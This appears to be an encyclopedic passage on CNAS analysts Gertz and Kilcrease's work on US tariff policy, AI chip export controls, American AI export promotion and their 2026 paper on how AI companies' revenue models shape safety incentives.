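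In late July 2026, Gertz and Kilcrease discussed the USMCA review talks on their podcast with a former Mexican ambassador to China and a former adviser to a Canadian prime minister. They were still asking what the United States wanted and what would happen if the talks left behind a "zombie USMCA".

### A year of tariffs

Kilcrease and Gertz opposed how Trump used tariffs in his second term, but not tariffs themselves. In *Foreign Affairs* in February 2025, they called his first round, against Canada, China and Mexico, a "strategic misstep". They found some reason for optimism in a wargame that CNAS ran on 17 March, in which teams playing foreign governments had to decide whether to retaliate against very high American tariffs, negotiate or give way. According to CNAS's *Game Over* (2025), the game ended fairly well, with the American team offering tariff relief to friendly countries that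 lowered their own barriers and joined in derisking from China.

Two weeks later, on what he called "Liberation Day", Trump announced tariffs on almost all imports. In *Tell Me How This Trade War Ends* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Kilcrease and Gertz agreed with him that the trade system needed a reset, though they thought the tariffs were already slowing growth and raising prices. They argued that Washington could use the tariffs to get the kind of agreements they had proposed, because most large economies depended on the American market and did not see China as a good substitute.

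In CNAS's *A Year After Liberation Day, Can Trump's Trade Wars Be Salvaged?*, published on 30 March 2026, they argued that the administration had largely wasted this chance. For economic pressure to work, they wrote, the other government must believe both that the threat is real and that the threats will stop if it gives in. Europe accepted an unbalanced trade deal in the summer of 2025, largely to keep the United States committed to its defence. Trump then threatened European countries with trade penalties in his attempt to acquire Greenland. Europe did not give up Greenland, and it repeatedly delayed carrying out the deal.

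China retaliated against the new tariffs with its own tariffs and controls on rare earth exports, forcing the United States to withdraw some of its harshest measures. Kilcrease and Gertz contrasted this with Trump's first term, when the tariffs on China did less economic damage than forecasters had expected and were popular enough that Biden kept them. Gertz had been more critical of those tariffs in 2018.

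The administration defended the tariffs on different grounds. Trump had said foreign countries would "pay for the privilege of access to our market", the Milwaukee television station TMJ4 (2026) reported. He had also promised that jobs and factories would come "roaring back", according to Michigan Public's *Have Trump's tariffs worked?* (2026). On the anniversary, the US Trade Representative's office credited the policy with protecting jobs and opening foreign markets to American farmers, ranchers and manufacturers.

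TMJ4 reported that after the tariffs' first year, prices had risen by nearly 2 percent, jobs had fallen and the promised manufacturing gains had not appeared. Supporters could reply that companies need more than a year to build factories, and that the tariffs had done less harm than many economists predicted. Gertz and Kilcrease also discussed the second point at a live podcast recording that April. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law. According to *Liberation Day*, from the manufacturers' association NAM, the average rate fell from 22.5 percent at its announcement to 11.6 percent, but that was still higher than at any time since the Second World War.

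Kilcrease and Gertz's claim that a better outcome was available is harder to check. Several governments signaled early that they would trade concessions for tariff relief, and Europe's deal shows that the pressure could produce results. But the wargame was a single exercise, and its American team kept its side of the bargain. CNAS's *A World Safe for Prosperity*, a project that grew out of the *Foreign Affairs* article, concluded from the wargame that success would require the United States to limit its own future use of tariffs. A president who values tariffs because he can threaten them at any moment has little reason to accept such a limit.

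Kilcrease and Gertz still saw hope in smaller deals. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had proposed a binding agreement among several countries on critical minerals, with tools such as minimum prices to keep Chinese producers from undercutting others. Kilcrease and Gertz urged allies to make it work and then try the same approach with semiconductors and medicines. In CNAS's *Invested Allies* (2026), Gertz and Eleanor Hume argued that with limited trust between Washington and Seoul, private investment could be a more durable basis for economic security cooperation than new government initiatives.

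Later in 2026, Kilcrease and Gertz outlined a possible sector agreement for older types of chips, a market in which China's share is growing. Each member would exclude such Chinese chips from its government purchases and open those purchases to suppliers from all the other members. Together, the members might then buy enough to keep manufacturers outside China in business.

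## Work on AI chips, AI exports and the AI business

Companies train and run advanced AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The United States can therefore influence where companies build AI systems, and much of Gertz's work on AI at CNAS is about how it should use that influence.

### The AI diffusion rule

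On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide licensing terms for exports of advanced AI chips. Axios' *Commerce unveils global AI export controls* (2025) reported that the department wanted to stop China from getting American technology through third countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. According to Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the controls depended on the destination, volume and end user.

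The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies could go on exporting chips to about 20 countries, mostly close allies, with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. The remaining 150 or so countries fell into a middle tier, with limits on how many chips they could buy. These limits would have applied to a company building a large data centre in Poland but not to one building in Germany.

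*Biden Administration Ignites Firestorm With Rules Governing A.I.’s Global Spread* (Swanson and Mickle, 2025), a *New York Times* report, featured Gertz four days before the AI diffusion rule came out. A week later, in the podcast episode *Biden’s Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (CNAS, 2025), he and his co-host Kilcrease discussed the rule and the prospects for a global system to control the spread of AI.

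Critics thought the rule would weaken the lead it was meant to protect. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and give middle-tier countries a reason to build computing systems without them. The seriousness of this risk depended on what else those countries could buy. Chinese manufacturers could not make enough advanced chips even for China, so most buyers had no other supplier in the short run, though that might change over ten years.

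The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took full effect. CNAS lists a later item by Gertz headlined "Trump May Not Replace Biden-Era AI Rule". In May 2026, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) noted in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that the administration still had not explained what, if anything, would replace it. They partly shared the critics' worry, writing that if the United States hoards its technology, other countries may build on Chinese systems, as many did when Huawei became the dominant supplier of 5G mobile networks. But they still wanted most of the world's advanced computing power to stay in the United States and allied countries, and they wanted foreign buyers to accept security conditions in return for American chips. The critics' argument counts more against tight limits on quantity than against conditions that a buyer can meet at modest cost.

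### Controls on chipmaking equipment

China can also try to make its own chips, but it needs some of the most complicated machines in the world to do so. In 2025 Gertz, Kilcrease and their CNAS colleague Ruby Scanlon urged the United States to be cautious about new controls on these machines and to work with allies.

Allies matter here because their companies are suppliers too. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes the Netherlands and Japan as global leaders in chipmaking tools alongside the United States. Washington restricted its own toolmakers more broadly than its allies restricted theirs, and CSIS found that this sped up Chinese efforts to remove American tools from production lines. If a Chinese factory replaces an American machine with a Japanese one, the American company loses the sale and the factory keeps working.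 Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that American controls burden allied economies unevenly and that Washington will have to offset some of the losses to keep allies' support.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told a House subcommittee that the United States should act first, extending its controls to foreign companies' tools until allied governments adopt equivalent rules. It can claim this power over a Dutch machine, for example, if the machine contains American parts or technology. Moving quickly matters because Chinese factories can stockpile equipment for as long as governments negotiate. But acting first could lead Dutch and Japanese companies to design out American parts too.

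The two sides disagree more about method than about aims. A year later, Gertz and Kilcrease themselves called for strict limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment and robust enforcement. Allied cooperation may have become harder to get in the meantime. In early 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that allies might be reluctant to bear the cost of controls now that the United States seemed comfortable selling advanced chips to China.

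### Selling American AI abroad

Trump's alternative to the diffusion rule was to promote American AI overseas. Under the American AI Exports Program, companies form groups and compete for federal support to sell packages of AI technology to foreign partners. A package can include chips, data centres, models and applications, together called the AI "stack". The Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

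Four months earlier, Gertz, Janet Egan, Daniel Remler and Scanlon had advised the department in CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). They called the program essential because Alibaba and Huawei were already marketing an "AI in a box" with Chinese chips, cloud services and models to customers with less technical expertise. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, also worked better than American ones in many languages.

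The main advice from Gertz and his co-authors was to spend public money only where it would change the outcome. They wanted the program to concentrate on "swing markets", where private companies might invest less than American strategic interests require. For example, if a health ministry in a lower-income country wants an AI system for its clinics, American cloud companies may see too little profit to bid, while a Chinese company offers a cheap complete package. The American offer would have to solve a practical problem for the clinics. It would also address fears of depending on the United States and use interoperable standards, so that the ministry could later replace one supplier without rebuilding everything. Companies from selected allied countries could also take part if their governments gave American companies the same access.

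Companies in the program would also have to follow national security safeguards that varied with what they supplied. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, put more weight on limiting government involvement. It noted that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were already closing large deals abroad, and warned against turning the program into a gatekeeper for American AI exports. The two sets of comments are compatible as long as the program is voluntary and covers only deals that would not otherwise happen, but they conflict if Washington applies the same safeguards to every sale, which is close to what Gertz and Kilcrease recommended in May 2026.

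Gertz and his co-authors also warned against selling China large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump had just said he would allow. They argued that China could use the American chips at home to improve its own AI, and export more of the chips it makes. By the following May, the administration had not approved sales in significant numbers, according to Gertz and Kilcrease.

Trust was the hardest of their conditions to meet. In mid-2026 the administration directed Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argued that this undermined the export drive. A foreign ministry that saw Washington cut off access to one American company's models would have reason to ask whether it could lose access to the models it used.

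### The truce with China

In October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in their trade war. For years before that, the United States had steadily added restrictions on technology exports to China, American investment there and transfers of personal data. In Just Security's *Key Trends that Will Shape Tech Policy in 2026*, a collection of short expert forecasts published in January 2026, Gertz argued that the administration had in effect paused new competitive measures for fear of upsetting the truce. It had not even imposed export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage.

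Gertz expected other parts of the government to fill some of the gap. Congress had just expanded the rules on investment in China. In late December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission restricted imports of drones from every foreign country, perhaps to avoid singling out China. The Commerce Department then dropped its own plan to restrict Chinese drones. Gertz thought later restrictions might follow the commission's approach. He also expected the truce to break down eventually, and warned companies not to plan as if the rivalry had ended.

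Several later events fit his account. In January 2026 the administration began to consider licences case by case for some previously restricted AI chips, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*. The administration had also suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by businesses on American blacklists. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that when Trump and Xi met in 2026, the US Trade Representative said they had not discussed chip export controls.

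But "paused" described the administration's large trade measures better than its AI policy. In April the White House announced an initiative against "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's, after American AI companies had accused Chinese ones of doing this without permission. In May the government issued guidance clarifying existing rules on when exporters need a licence to supply advanced computing technology to Chinese-owned businesses outside China.

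Gertz's short article dealt mainly with the American side, and China showed less restraint than the United States. Chu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce*, that Beijing had used the trade truce to widen its controls on supply chains and critical technology. The truce was due to expire in November 2026, and the law firm Fenwick expected the Affiliates Rule to return late that year (*CLE Takeaways*).

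### *Who Will Make Money on AI?*

Gertz and Kilcrease's discussion paper of May 2026 is about AI companies. Private companies are leading AI development, whereas governments led the early development of nuclear technology. Who pays these companies will therefore partly determine what they build and how carefully. Gertz and Kilcrease thought that security experts had followed the technology closely but not the business. The two interviewed dozens of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and the United Arab Emirates, including chip designers, investors, officials and companies that use AI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the work.

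They judged each way of making money against three American security interests. The first is to get the benefits of AI while limiting misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The second is to have reliable systems that people can control. The third is to keep the United States ahead of China in developing AI and spreading it around the world. These interests can conflict, because a country racing to stay ahead may neglect safety but may fall behind if it stops to resolve every risk.

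| Main customer | How the AI company earns money | Pressure towards safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | Large recurring subscriptions | Strong, because failures are costly and may break regulations | Buyers struggle to compare the risks of different products |
| Consumers | Advertising, small subscriptions, shopping links, data | Weak | Users rarely see or pay for risks to others |
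| Governments | Contracts for public services and defence | Very strong on reliability | Governments may want safeguards removed |
| The company itself | Better products, advertising, research or trading | Weak, because there is no outside buyer | Outsiders cannot see what the system does |

Most of the industry insiders Gertz and Kilcrease interviewed expected businesses to become the largest market for AI. The two considered this good news. A power company will want to understand an AI system before letting it make decisions, and its cybersecurity staff will monitor what the system does. If such customers provide most of the revenue, AI companies could compete to be the most reliable.

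This hope has two problems. First, the market may grow slowly. A US Census Bureau survey found that only 18 percent of American businesses used AI for any function. (Data from the payments company Ramp put the figure near 50 percent, but its customers are unusually keen to adopt technology.) Second, businesses pay only for safety that protects themselves. A bank wants a model that does not leak its customers' data, but gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. Gertz and Kilcrease call the wider benefits "imperfect", and those benefits are probably much larger for reliability than for preventing misuse.

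Governments care about catastrophes that a bank can ignore, and as customers they can write safety requirements into their contracts. But they also have armies and police forces, and can press for lower standards in contracts for those uses. When Gertz and Kilcrease wrote, Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing whether the company should relax its safeguards for military use.

The effects on global spread are different. Chip companies want to sell everywhere, including in China. Many foreign governments want "sovereign AI" that they control, and start-ups often want whatever is cheapest. One estimate put open-weight models at about 30 percent of the market, at roughly a tenth of the price of equivalent closed models. Most of the leading open models were Chinese. An American industry that relies on expensive business subscriptions might be fairly safe and still leave much of the world to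 Chinese suppliers.

#### A company that keeps its AI to itself

Gertz and Kilcrease illustrate internal use with a biotechnology company that builds its own AI models to automate its research. The company earns money from the drugs the models help discover, so it does not need to sell the models.

This changes the company's incentives at each step. No outside customer asks how the models work or tests them. The company has reason to keep its methods secret from competitors, and it may spend less on safeguards because it expects only its own scientists to use the models. If automated experiments accidentally produce a dangerous pathogen, people outside the company may not learn of the risk until it is too late. Someone could also steal or leak the models, which would then reach the public with weak safeguards.

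One advantage of secrecy is that a few dozen employees are less likely to include a terrorist than the customers of a public service are. Selling the models to any willing buyer would bring more scrutiny but also more opportunities for misuse, so neither choice is clearly safer. Keeping the models in-house also would not spread American AI abroad, although the drugs might sell worldwide.

As a remedy, Gertz and Kilcrease propose requiring AI developers to tell the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when a system crosses defined technical thresholds related to weapons or seriously departs from what its developers intended. The reports would at first be confidential, to avoid revealing new weaknesses to attackers, and the requirement would cover systems that a company never sells. A company with public shareholders might also have to tell them about serious risks. Disclosure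 would work only if companies tested their models well enough to notice the danger, and a company with no customers to satisfy has less reason to run those tests.

#### How many companies, and what the government should do

The number of competitors matters, as does who their customers are. If one company had a monopoly on powerful AI, it could guard the technology closely and take time over safety. Gertz and Kilcrease use Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its Mythos model to approved users as an example of what tight control can achieve. But society would depend so heavily on a monopolist that the government might be unable to regulate it. A great many suppliers would prevent any one of them from having that power, but would also make it impossible to keep dangerous systems from criminals. Safeguards also cost money. By one estimate, they take up 5 to 16 percent of the computing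 power needed to run leading models, which puts a company at a serious disadvantage against a rival that skips them.

Gertz and Kilcrease thought a market with a few large companies was the most likely outcome, and saw advantages in it. Customers could leave a company that abused its position, and officials could bring the companies together to agree on safety practices. But the companies might still race each other. They also often own stakes in their suppliers and customers, so if one got into trouble, others could follow. Nvidia, for instance, invested in OpenAI, which committed to buying Nvidia's chips.

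Because the technology changes faster than officials can write rules, they preferred to change incentives over issuing detailed regulations. Their recommendations fall into three groups:

- On chips and data centres, the government should build more capacity at home, keep strict limits on China and help American companies sell elsewhere. Foreign buyers would have to secure their data centres, check who their customers are and audit how those customers use AI.
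- To help buyers reward safe products, it should require more disclosure, clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, support insurance and independent certification, and set high standards in its own contracts.
- On competition, it should say how much concentration is acceptable and let companies share safety information without breaking antitrust law. It should also assess the risks of Chinese models and encourage American open-weight ones.

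The second group follows most directly from their analysis. Businesses may want safe AI but cannot easily find it, since the documents that companies publish about their models are mainly useful to technical experts. Insurers could charge less for safer systems, but some have begun to exclude AI from their general policies because they cannot price the risk. Clearer liability and certification would help insurers. Gertz and Kilcrease would like Congress to settle liability in advance, though they expect the courts may have to do it case by case. Their advice on disclosure to investors was timely, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time.

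Their support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the rest of their position. American open models would give cost-conscious customers an alternative to Chinese ones, which serves the third security interest. But as Gertz and Kilcrease point out, anyone with enough skill can remove an open model's safeguards. They ask for "safe and secure" open models without explaining how a developer could keep them that way after release.

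Gertz and Kilcrease acknowledged that chip controls have limits. If several powerful open models could run on small clusters of computers, restrictions on computing power might not stop an individual from using one in a cyberattack. Large-scale misuse would still require many chips, and China would also need many to deploy AI widely. To protect against smaller attackers, they concluded, governments would also have to make computer networks and public health systems better able to withstand an attack.
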